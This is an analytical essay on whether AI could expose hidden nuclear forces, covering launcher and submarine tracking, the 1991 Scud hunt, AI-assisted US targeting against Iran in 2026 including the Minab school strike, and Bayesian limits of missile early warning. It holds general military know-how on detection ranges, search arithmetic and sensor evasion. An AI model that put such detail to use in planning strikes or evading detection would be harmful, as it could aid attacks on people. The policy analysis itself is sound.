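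Fetter and Sankaran think a capable adversary should be able to counter tracking at each step. Crews can communicate by landline, laser or very short radio bursts. Radar-absorbing materials and radar jammers make launchers harder to detect, and hundreds of cheap false transmitters for every real one would overwhelm a search for signals. Fetter and Sankaran are therefore not much alarmed by small satellites, but they doubt that states will feel safe enough to do without larger arsenals.

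Long and Green would answer that keeping radio silence and reaching launchers only by landline or courier ties them to fixed places, slows their orders, and may cut them off if the first strike destroys the telephone network. A government could let commanders fire on their own authority, but this is dangerous, and Long and Green knew of no evidence that even Pakistan had done so, despite strong pressure to do it with its short-range weapons. The disagreement is partly about how much control a frightened government would give up to keep its nuclear weapons hidden.

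Lieber and Press argue more broadly that a revolution in remote sensing has undercut concealment, just as missile accuracy has undercut hardening. The comparison has limits because the owner of a mobile launcher can respond to a new sensor by changing how the launcher looks, moves or communicates, while the owner of a silo can do little once a missile is accurate enough to destroy it. Accuracy also adds little against a launcher whose position is uncertain by 20 kilometres.

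Kallenborn expects AI to pose no day-to-day danger to hidden forces, but thinks it might help to open a brief window in which an attacker knows where all of them are. How often this could happen depends on the size of the force. If an attacker can see each launcher 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it sees all the launchers in a force of 10 at once about 35 percent of the time. With a force of 100, it sees them all at once for about 14 minutes a year, which is less than the flight time of its missiles.

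### How navies hear submarines

Radio waves, including radar, hardly penetrate seawater, and light fades within a few hundred metres even in the clearest ocean. Sound travels much farther, so navies find submarines mainly by listening for them, which is called passive sonar. A ship can also use active sonar, sending out a pulse of sound and listening for the echo, but the pulse reveals the ship.

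Sound sometimes carries for hundreds of kilometres underwater. It moves fast in the warm water near the surface, slows in the colder water below, and speeds up again farther down as pressure rises. Sound bends towards the layer where it travels most slowly, so some of it stays trapped there instead of spreading through the whole depth of the ocean. Long and Green describe how the United States placed a network of underwater microphones, called SOSUS, to exploit this layer and used extensive signal processing to remove noise.

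SOSUS located a submarine only roughly. Aircraft and attack submarines then closed in, and an attack submarine might follow its target for an entire patrol. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the boats carrying them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States, which made them easier to track. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with Soviet submarines they were following.

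In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them there, and the water was too shallow for the deep sound layer. The US Navy responded with ships that towed long lines of microphones and with sensors it could lay quickly near the patrol areas. It also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he had felt able to "do something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice.

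This is stronger evidence of vulnerability than anything public about mobile missiles, though it comes from a long effort to track noisy submarines in favourable geography. It also predates modern AI, which suggests that secrecy about tracking at sea deserves as much suspicion as secrecy about tracking on land.

### Whether AI could make the ocean transparent

ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American officials, discusses the possibility that future AI could make the oceans transparent and what would then happen to nuclear submarines. AI could help find submarines by picking out faint signals from the noise of ships, waves, rain and animals. A trained network might detect patterns that operators and older software miss.

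How far this extends a sensor's range depends on how fast the signal weakens. Away from the special sound layer, the intensity of a sound falls roughly with the square of the distance, so software that can detect a signal a quarter as strong doubles the range. Conversely, reducing the sound a submarine emits to a hundredth cuts the range at which a given sensor can detect it to about a tenth. The developers also need recordings of real submarines on patrol, which are scarce for the same reason as pictures of launchers.

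Magnetic signals fade more steeply with distance. A steel submarine slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor has to be 1,000 times as sensitive to detect it 10 times as far away. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that conventional sensors can detect a missile submarine at a few hundred metres if it has been well treated to reduce its magnetism. A superconducting sensor 1,000 times as sensitive might manage a few kilometres, and one at the theoretical limit of quantum physics perhaps 10 kilometres. At that sensitivity, natural variation in the Earth's field is many orders of magnitude larger than the smallest signal the sensor can detect. Arrays of sensors and good software can cancel part of this noise, and AI might help most with this task.

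Other methods have a shorter range or more limited uses. A fast submarine near the surface raises waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to point it. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres would leave no detectable waves. Gravity sensors would be very hard to fool, but they would work only within a few hundred metres.

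These ranges are small compared with the area to be searched. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and still reach targets in Russia. A drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour, with a reliable sensor that has a range of 5 kilometres, would sweep a strip 10 kilometres wide and cover 28,800 square kilometres a day. Scanning the whole area daily would therefore require about 10,000 drones in the air at all times, or about 100,000 of the slower underwater vehicles. Fetter and Sankaran compare these figures to the total numbers of commercial aircraft in flight and ships at sea.

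If AI doubled the sensor's range, the searcher would need half as many drones, but that is still 5,000. Even then, a submarine moving at 5 knots could travel 220 kilometres between daily scans. False alarms would add to the work. A 5-kilometre sensor covers one patch of sea at a time, and the search area contains nearly 4 million patches of that size. If the software raised a false alarm in one patch out of 10,000, it would report almost 400 submarines a day that were not there.

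Kallenborn observes that someone who sees a submarine leave its base near Seattle has far less ocean to search, and mentions press reports of unidentified drones over that base. At 10 kilometres an hour, the submarine could be anywhere within about 180,000 square kilometres after a day, or a smaller area if coastlines block its way. After a week, the area grows to nearly 9 million square kilometres, about 3 percent of the full patrol area. The sighting therefore gives the searcher a large advantage, but only briefly unless another submarine or an underwater drone follows from the start.

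Following a submarine is also the task at which present technology is weakest. The Pentagon's research agency has tested long-endurance underwater drones that might one day track submarines, but Fetter and Sankaran think only a nuclear-powered drone could match a missile submarine's speed and endurance. A missile submarine could also release magnetic decoys.

A line of sensors across a narrow passage is more plausible than surveillance of the open ocean. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that quantum sensors could detect very quiet submarines passing through places such as the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. A country whose submarines have to use such passages, or that keeps only one or two boats at sea, would therefore have reason to worry long before submarines could be tracked across the open ocean.

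## Searches for mobile launchers in war, 1991 to 2026

No country has tried to destroy another's nuclear launchers, so the closest evidence comes from wars in which one side hunted launchers armed with conventional missiles. The United States has taken part in two large hunts, in Iraq in 1991 and in Iran in 2026. The hunt in Iraq took place long before modern image recognition, while in Iran American planners used AI from the first day.

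### The Scud hunt of 1991

Iraq fired about 90 Soviet-designed Scud ballistic missiles during the 1991 Gulf War. The official American study of the war, the *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, counted roughly 1,500 coalition strikes against the Scud force, including its suspected hiding places and factories. Aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers. It concluded that most or all of the objects they hit were decoys, tanker trucks or other false targets.

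Iraqi launches still fell from about five a day early in the war to one or two a day later. Crews who have to hide and move fire less often, so the hunt may have helped even if it destroyed nothing. But anyone who judged by the pilots' claims or the falling number of launches would have greatly overestimated how many launchers had been destroyed.

### How the United States used AI against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 by 6 April. A ceasefire between the United States and Iran took effect on 8 April, but further strikes followed later in the year.

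Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, a descendant of Project Maven made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs and lets users manage an operation from choosing targets onwards. A Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), found that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

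The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and ranking targets, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, said that AI helped his staff get through vast amounts of information and that people made the final decision on what to attack and when. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

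These accounts show that AI made planning much faster, but they don't say how many launchers it found, how many it missed or how often it flagged the wrong vehicle. Much of the work involved locations that intelligence agencies already had on file. Some of those files were several years old, and planners reportedly added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Sorting such files quickly is a different task from recognising a hidden launcher.

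### How many launchers survived

Israel and the United States gave launchers priority because Iran could not use its remaining missiles without them. Officials, most of them anonymous, then gave reporters estimates of the damage. Bloomberg (2026) published the March figures. Business Standard's *Iran has significant missile capability despite US-Israel strikes* describes an American assessment that CNN obtained in early April. Report's *Iran still able to access around 70% of its pre-war missile stocks* (2026) gives the New York Times' later figures, and Iran International's *Iran retains significant military capability* (2026) gives those from CBS News.

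| Date in 2026 | Launchers | Who made the estimate | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | 60% destroyed | Apparently the Israeli military | Bloomberg |
| 12 March | Two-thirds destroyed | Israeli military officials | Bloomberg |
| 12 March | 60% destroyed | Two Western estimates | Bloomberg |
| Early April | Nearly half intact, including some buried but not destroyed | US intelligence | CNN, via Business Standard |
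| 8 April | About half available | US intelligence and military officials | New York Times, via Report |
| 8 April | About half intact | US officials | CBS News, via Iran International |
| By 19 April | About 60% available, after Iran dug out 100 | US intelligence and military officials | New York Times, via Report |

The officials behind the table's estimates were probably counting different things, since otherwise the surviving share of launchers would have risen from about 40 percent in mid-March to about half in early April, while the bombing continued. A launcher trapped in a collapsed tunnel might be destroyed in one count, intact in a second and unavailable in a third. Even the two American estimates from early April do not match exactly, since CNN's half included buried launchers and the New York Times' half apparently left out the 100 that Iran later recovered.

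Kurdistan24's *CNN: US Intelligence Says Iran Still Has Thousands of Drones, Missiles* reports that the Pentagon called CNN's report "completely wrong" and that the White House replied that Iranian missile and drone attacks had fallen by 90 percent. Centcom had reported a fall of more than 80 percent by 12 March. But the firing rate can fall even if half the launchers are intact, as the Scud hunt had shown.

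A recent case also gave reason to be careful with official claims of success. After the United States joined Israel's 12-day war against Iran in June 2025, President Trump said that American strikes had "obliterated" Iranian nuclear sites. The Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that they had not. According to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the assessment angered the White House, and the agency's director later lost his job. Analysts who remember this may hesitate to report that a strike has failed, which is a serious problem for any leader who needs to know how many launchers are left.

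It is also unclear how many launchers Iran had when the war began. If recovering 100 launchers raised the available share from 50 to 60 percent, the original force was about 1,000. But both percentages are rounded, and if the true increase was between 5 and 15 percentage points, the total was between about 700 and 2,000.

The missile figures are even harder to reconcile, and at least one must be badly wrong. An Israeli estimate gave Iran close to 2,500 ballistic missiles before the war. By mid-April Iran had fired at least 1,850, according to official Gulf and Israeli reports cited in The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says*. That leaves about 650, even if the bombing destroyed none. Yet American officials expected Iran to have about 70 percent of its pre-war stock, or 1,750 missiles by the Israeli estimate, once it had dug out the buried ones.

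By November, American officials put Iran's stock at 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, Israeli officials at more than 1,500, and a Western official at 1,700 or more, as Stephen N R (2026) reports in *Has Iran’s surviving missile arsenal changed Trump’s war calculations?*. The Western official thought Iran might be building 50 a month, which would account for only about 350 since the ceasefire. The Americans called their estimate low-confidence. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, said such work "can be extremely low confidence even with all the classified information", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*.

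Almost nine months after the war began, the United States could still only estimate the number of Iran's missiles to within a range of 1,000, which would be far too uncertain for planning a disarming strike.

### Why the count levelled off

If all Iranian launchers had been equally easy to find, the second week of bombing should have destroyed roughly the same share of the remaining launchers as the first. For example, if the first week had destroyed 60 percent of the force, the second would have destroyed 60 percent of the remaining 40 percent, for a total of 84 percent. The estimated total for 12 March was only 60 to 67 percent.

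A force that is partly exposed and partly well hidden fits these numbers better. Suppose that 60 percent of the launchers are in the open and 40 percent are in tunnels. Each day, the attacker destroys 30 percent of the surviving launchers in the open and 1 percent of those in tunnels. It would have destroyed 58 percent of the whole force after one week and 65 percent after two. These daily rates are illustrative, but they show how a search can go well at first, when it mainly finds the easiest launchers, and then make little further progress.

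Iran had dispersed launchers across a large country and kept moving them between sites. Others were in tunnels and caves, so recognition software had no images of them to process. Bombing a tunnel entrance could trap a launcher inside, but only until its crew dug it out.

Iran may also have been saving launchers by using them less. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested to Bloomberg that Iran was slowing its missile operations and relying more on Shaheds, its cheap attack drones. A missile's hot exhaust shows searchers where to look, so a launcher that does not fire is harder to find. By 12 March Iran had fired more than 2,400 Shaheds and at least 789 ballistic missiles. Its fire at Gulf targets had settled at about 21 missiles a day, which suggests rationing, although damage to its launchers could also explain the rate.

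The attackers could not search completely freely from the air either. Israel estimated that as much as 80 percent of Iran's air defences were gone, but weapons such as the 358 missile remained. The 358 can circle until it detects an aircraft, and it homes in on heat rather than using radar, so a pilot may get little warning. Its launch equipment is small and easy to hide. Such weapons made it riskier to keep aircraft over a suspected hiding place long enough to follow whatever came out.

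Better image recognition could have helped identify launchers parked in the open among other vehicles, but it would have done much less about tunnels, silent launchers or dangerous airspace.

Iran had also prepared for this war after the one in June 2025. According to Western military intelligence assessments, its planning limited the damage to its missiles and drones. Its leaders gave provincial commanders more power to act independently, a strategy they called "mosaic" defence, and arranged in advance to replace any commanders the attackers killed.

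### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

Most of what is known about the causes comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon had not published its investigation as of October. That month, officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says the investigation had been nearly complete for several months by then.

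The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images indicate that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery in which the school did not appear. This seems to conflict with the commercial image from 2018, but both accounts attribute the error to old data.

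People had several chances to catch the mistake. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, citing CNN, says the Pentagon's target-development software contained repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence. Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency" as they hurried to supply targets for the start of the war. Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site. The officials were unsure whether a review would have saved the school.

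AI matters here mainly because people expected too much of it. The site was already misclassified when it was entered into Maven, and it came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Investigators could not say why some Centcom staff had assumed that Maven would flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir denied responsibility for the underlying data and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. It has since added a function that looks for such problems in the data, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies.

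People gave the software a false label for the school, the software passed it on quickly, and those who should have questioned it either trusted the software or ignored its warnings. The public evidence does not show that an image classifier mistook the school for a base, or that AI chose the school on its own. United Nations investigators held the United States responsible. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

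Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, sees Minab as a warning about using AI-generated assessments in nuclear decisions without checking the intelligence behind them. The warning also applies to searches for mobile launchers, where there is much less time to check. The United States had years to correct its records on the school, but a report of a launcher's position can be out of date within minutes.

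Minab also shows a danger of false positives that is easy to overlook in calculations about disarming strikes. An attacker who wants to miss no launcher has to accept many doubtful targets, and mistakenly striking one can destroy a school if the weapon is conventional and could destroy a town if it is nuclear.

### What the war can tell us about nuclear forces

Even by the Israeli estimate, a third of Iran's launchers survived the first two weeks, whereas a disarming strike must leave almost none. This is consistent with Loss and Johnson's view that AI by itself does not make such a strike possible. But Iran is not a nuclear power, and some of the differences would make a disarming strike on a nuclear power harder, while others would make it easier.

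In some ways the attackers had an easier task than they would against a nuclear force. They had 39 days before the ceasefire, so they could search the same area repeatedly and learn from each Iranian launch. A disarming strike has to succeed before the other side fires at all. Iran also had to use its launchers to fight the war, while a nuclear launcher can stay hidden until it is needed. Russia and China would probably defend their airspace better than Iran did.

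The searches were harder because the attackers used conventional weapons. A conventional bomb usually has to land within metres of a launcher, so the attacker needs its exact position. A nuclear warhead that destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, as in the earlier illustration, covers about 28 square kilometres, so intelligence too vague for a conventional bomb might be good enough. A nuclear attack might also bury more launchers and keep them buried for longer. Iran recovered about 100 buried launchers in the first 11 days of a ceasefire, but crews digging after a nuclear attack might have to work in radioactive fallout.

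Iran's decentralised command helped a conventional force keep fighting after its leaders were dead. Nuclear powers may find such a system hard to copy because they are reluctant to let local commanders fire on their own authority.

The outbreak of the war is weak evidence of whether a few surviving nuclear weapons would deter an attack. The United States and Israel went to war while Iran's missile force was intact, knowing that Iran would probably retaliate with conventional warheads. They could accept damage from hundreds of these. Even so, officials told the Wall Street Journal in November that Iran's recovery of much of its military strength had affected Trump's decisions about further strikes.

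AI's contribution is also impossible to separate from other factors. If the estimates are roughly right, the attackers did far better in 2026 than the coalition did in 1991, but they also had 35 years of improvements in satellites, drones and guided weapons, and there is no equivalent campaign without AI for comparison. A useful test would need records of which launchers the software found before human analysts did and which it missed. The attackers may have the first record, but only Iran could supply much of the second.

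## AI in early warning and the problem of rare events

The crews of an early-warning system must recognise a nuclear missile attack the first time one happens, and until then they must dismiss everything that resembles one. They cannot learn as they go, the way the forces that hunted Iran's launchers could.

### From launch to warning

Satellites can detect the hot plume from a missile's motor in infrared light shortly after launch. Minutes later, the missile comes into view of ground-based radars, which track the missile itself. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) called this reliance on two physical effects a fundamental and critical feature of the American system because it lets officers cross-check ambiguous data.

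The cross-check works because something that causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor will seldom cause one in the other. Sunlight can look like a missile plume to an infrared satellite, but it produces no radar echo. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland reported echoes from the Moon as a missile attack, but the Moon has no plume for a satellite to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites and radars each raise 10 false alarms a year, independently, and that commanders act only when a radar alarm follows a satellite alarm within 30 minutes. False alarms would then coincide in this way about once in 175 years.

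Waiting for the second sensor leaves less time to decide whether to launch. A long-range missile flies for about 30 minutes. Infrared satellites gave the United States 25 to 30 minutes of warning, while the radars of the early 1960s gave about 15, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive study of declassified documents. Forces then need 5 to 15 minutes to carry out a launch order, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), a study by McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues for the US State Department. A government that waited for those radars and still wanted to launch before the warheads landed would therefore have had at most 10 minutes to decide, and possibly none. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes.

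A missile launched from a submarine near the coast leaves even less time to respond. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a false report of such a launch off Oregon. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, said the report had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

These deadlines bind only a government that doubts whether its second-strike force or its command system would survive.

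Officers constantly evaluate ambiguous reports. In 1979 the American command posts held 1,544 routine conferences about their sensor data, and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. The next step up, a threat assessment conference, brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hart and Goldwater counted four of these between October 1979 and June 1980, none of them about a real attack. The last step, a missile attack conference, would bring in the president, but nobody had called one by the time of their report.

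### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US–Canadian command that issues missile warnings, showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Software that simulated an attack to test the computers had somehow entered the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. The National Security Archive calls press reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape a distortion. Officers cancelled the alert because neither the satellites nor the radars showed an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. NORAD then built a separate site for testing software, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

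The best-known story about that night may be about a different night. In his memoirs, Robert Gates, a former CIA director, describes how Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 Soviet missiles, then raised the number to 2,200, and finally said it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive places the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The number 2,200 fits the June 1980 fault well, but 250 does not.

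That fault was in a 46-cent circuit, in the equipment that turned NORAD's findings into messages for other command posts. NORAD continuously sent test messages to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

On 3 June the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. About two minutes after the first report, the duty officer ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes into the alarm, a screen at the Pentagon showed 200 submarine-launched missiles.

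Hart and Goldwater list three clues that exposed the error. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. Officers could check the first clue on a second display because the satellites and one type of radar sent data directly to every command post, bypassing NORAD's computers. Even so, the alert lasted 33 minutes, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific.

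The fault had already appeared on 28 May, when false missile counts showed for a few seconds at two command posts, according to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which reconstructs the events from declassified documents. The alarm recurred on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater said the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and taken no irrevocable step. But the General Accounting Office (GAO) told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

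The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 began when a satellite reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives the probable cause as sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana. Near the equinox, the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite.

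Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. Physics Today reports that he also distrusted the new satellites and that ground radar showed nothing unusual. The following year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite in a different orbit so it could always view the American missile fields from two angles. Both satellites used infrared, but the same reflection could not cause a false alarm in both. Even sensors of the same kind can check each other if they do not share a cause of error.

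A better classifier of infrared signals might have prevented the false alarm of 1983, but it would not have prevented those of 1979 and 1980, which came from errors in the computers and communications behind the sensors.

### Many launches and no attacks

Satellites record missile plumes when states test missiles, train their crews and fire conventional missiles in wars. A model can learn from these recordings what a launch looks like, but there are no recordings of a nuclear missile attack for it to learn from.

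It can be hard to tell whether a launch is an attack, even when the sensors work. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. The launches were real, so even a perfect launch detector would have reported them. Early tracking of one missile gave a range of possible impact points that appeared to include the United States, and this led to one of the four threat assessment conferences.

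As a missile flies, radars can use physics to calculate more and more precisely where it will land, so a government that sees hundreds of warheads on course for its territory does not need a model trained on past attacks. The lack of data on past attacks matters most in the first minutes after launch, when the tracks are still uncertain, and in the days before, when analysts try to infer an enemy's intentions from its behaviour.

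McDonnell and colleagues warn that most of the data available for those judgments come from peacetime, because crises and wars are rare and each is different. In their example, a model gives too much weight to routine changes in how an adversary moves its nuclear forces, and another system combines this output with other signs and alerts leaders that an attack may be coming.

Developers can fill the gap with simulated attacks, but the model then learns what the simulation's designers expect. Petrov's rule about five missiles was a similar expectation. It led him to the right conclusion in 1983, but it would have failed against an enemy who opened with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership. A model trained on simulated attacks could also mistake a simulation for a real one. In 1979, software written to imitate a Soviet attack put a false attack on NORAD's screens, and a model trained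 on similar simulations would probably have classified it as real.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

The arithmetic that made most reports of rare launchers wrong applies even more strongly to attacks. Let *a* be the chance of an attack on a given day, D the chance that the system detects it, and F the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

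P(attack, given an alarm) = D*a* / (D*a* + F(1 − *a*))

Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises one false alarm every ten years. Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, we would expect one attack, which the system would very probably detect, and 274 false alarms. About 0.4 percent of alarms would therefore be real.

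Raising the detection rate, D, from 99 to 100 percent hardly helps, because the probability that an alarm is real stays at about 0.4 percent. Making false alarms rarer helps a great deal, but they would have to be about 25,000 years apart for an alarm to be 90 percent likely to be real.

The daily chance of attack, which statisticians call the prior, matters just as much:

| Daily chance of attack | One false alarm in 10 years | One in 100 years | One in 1,000 years |
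|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.04% | 0.4% | 3% |
| 1 in a million | 0.4% | 3% | 27% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 27% | 78% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27% | 78% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 97% | 99.7% |

Raising the prior probability of attack tenfold has nearly the same effect on the chance that an alarm is real as cutting the false alarm rate tenfold. If leaders think a crisis has raised the daily chance of attack from one in a million to one in a thousand, their estimate of the chance that the same alarm from the same equipment is real rises from 0.4 to 78 percent.

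No data can establish the prior probability of an attack on a given day. If that probability had been one in 8,000 every day since the early 1960s, the world would have had about a 5 percent chance of reaching 2026 without an attack. The record makes a much higher average unlikely, but it is compatible with one in 8,000, one in a million or one in a billion. With one false alarm every ten years, the probability that an alarm is real ranges from almost zero to 31 percent across these values. The record is also a very poor guide to the probability of an attack during any particular crisis, when it might be far above average.

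Leaders who take the 78 percent at face value would also be assuming that a crisis leaves the false alarm rate unchanged. But forces move more in a crisis, and an enemy or a third party has more reason to plant false data. If false alarms rose to one a year, the figure would fall back to 27 percent.

Choosing the prior probability of an attack is largely a political judgment about the adversary. In 1983 Soviet leaders worried that a coming NATO exercise was cover for an invasion. An officer who shared that fear had reason to believe a satellite warning of attack. If developers build a prior into warning software, they make this judgment in advance, and leaders may not know what it was.

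### Current projects

The US Space Force follows more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and gets about 1,200 false alarms for every real one, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). It has funded machine-learning software that filters out false alarms by examining dozens of features of each track, such as its speed, motion and altitude. In a study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the software was able to remove 80 percent of the false ones without discarding any real event.

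Reim reports in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that Northrop Grumman developed the algorithms for the current generation of infrared satellites. The company's own page, *Ground Systems*, puts the reduction in false tracks at 70 percent and explains that the software draws on archives of real and false tracks. The Space Force planned to put the software into operation in 2025. The 80 and 70 percent figures predate its use, so they describe a test and a goal.

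An 80 percent reduction would still leave about 240 false alarms for each real event. Operators already sort these reports every day, and nearly all of them are far less serious than the alarms of 1979 and 1980. The software would mainly give operators more time for the reports that remain. Its worst possible error would be to discard a report of a real missile before anyone sees it. This is most likely with a new kind of missile that the archives do not contain. The software missed no real events in the study, which is encouraging but cannot rule out rare misses.

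In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the American military, asked companies for more ambitious software, which would combine video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The request, DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, calls for alerts with confidence scores within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The alerts should be able to support human analysts or "automated workflows". The request does not specifically mention nuclear warning. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes it alongside several partnerships between arms makers and AI companies for missile defence.

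A confidence score on an attack warning would contain a hidden prior. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events. A score of 99 percent then means that an event would be 99 percent likely to be an attack if half of all such events were attacks. If only one in a million were an attack, the probability would be about 0.01 percent. Users can't make this correction without knowing the mix of the training data and choosing a prior. DIU requires transparent reasoning, documentation of the training data and a record of where the data came from, which would help users learn the mix.

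The five seconds also cover only a small part of the timeline, because they start when the data arrives. Faster software can't shorten the time a missile takes to rise above a radar's horizon.

### Catching faults and gaining time

AI could still help by checking the equipment. Agahi points out that software can look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that suggest a malfunction, and can compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. This matters because technical failures caused several of the historical alarms. Software that noticed the brief false counts of 28 May 1980 could have identified the faulty circuit a week before its false warning sent crews to their bombers.

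The checks that NORAD adopted after June 1980 were ordinary programming. One checked that each outgoing message matched the incoming data. Another changed the format of line-check messages so that they had no space for a number of missiles. Machine learning is more useful for faults nobody has anticipated, but it may not be able to tell a fault from an attack. An enemy might begin by destroying or blinding sensors, and McDonnell and colleagues describe how a model could mistake a technical loss of contact with several sensors for the start of an attack.

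AI might also give leaders more time. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that it could watch for preparations such as unusual vehicle movements around nuclear bases, which might give warning well before any launch, and could speed up the delivery of orders. A government that can send orders faster can wait longer before deciding. They also warn that if each side uses AI to act faster, each may feel that it has less time to think.

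Preparations for a launch are weaker evidence of an attack than a missile's exhaust plume, because a government that disperses its launchers out of fear of an attack may look much like one that is planning its own. Warnings based on preparations would therefore come earlier but have a higher false alarm rate. They would also raise leaders' estimate of the chance of attack on any given day, making them readier to believe the next satellite alarm.

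Jaganath Sankaran, quoted by McDonnell and colleagues, has proposed a more limited role for AI, in which a system could counter overwhelming fear by indicating that a nuclear launch "isn't happening". Such a system would never raise an alarm. If it wrongly ruled out a real launch, leaders could lose the chance to launch early, but for a state with a secure second-strike force, that is less dangerous than a false alarm.

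### Whether fused sensors can still check each other

The Space Force is already moving towards more sensor fusion. Its new ground system, FORGE, is meant to gather and quickly fuse data from satellites and ground sensors, according to Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win*. Space Operations Command accepted FORGE's missile-warning data processing for operational use in September 2025. Fusion is useful because two faint signals that mean little separately can be strong evidence together. But if one model combines the sensor data and shows operators only the result, they may lose the independent check that a second sensor provides.

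In the earlier illustration, satellites and radars each raised 10 false alarms a year, and these coincided by chance once in 175 years. Suppose that the same model processes data from both, and that 1 percent of the satellites' false alarms also lead it to misread the radar data. The cause might be a software fault, a poisoned training set, or the model giving the radar data less weight whenever the satellites report a launch. Such errors would produce a double alarm about once in ten years. With a one-in-a-million daily chance of attack, the probability that a double alarm is real would fall from about 6 percent to about 0.4 percent. Operators would still see that two sensors agreed, and might think the evidence was much stronger than it was.

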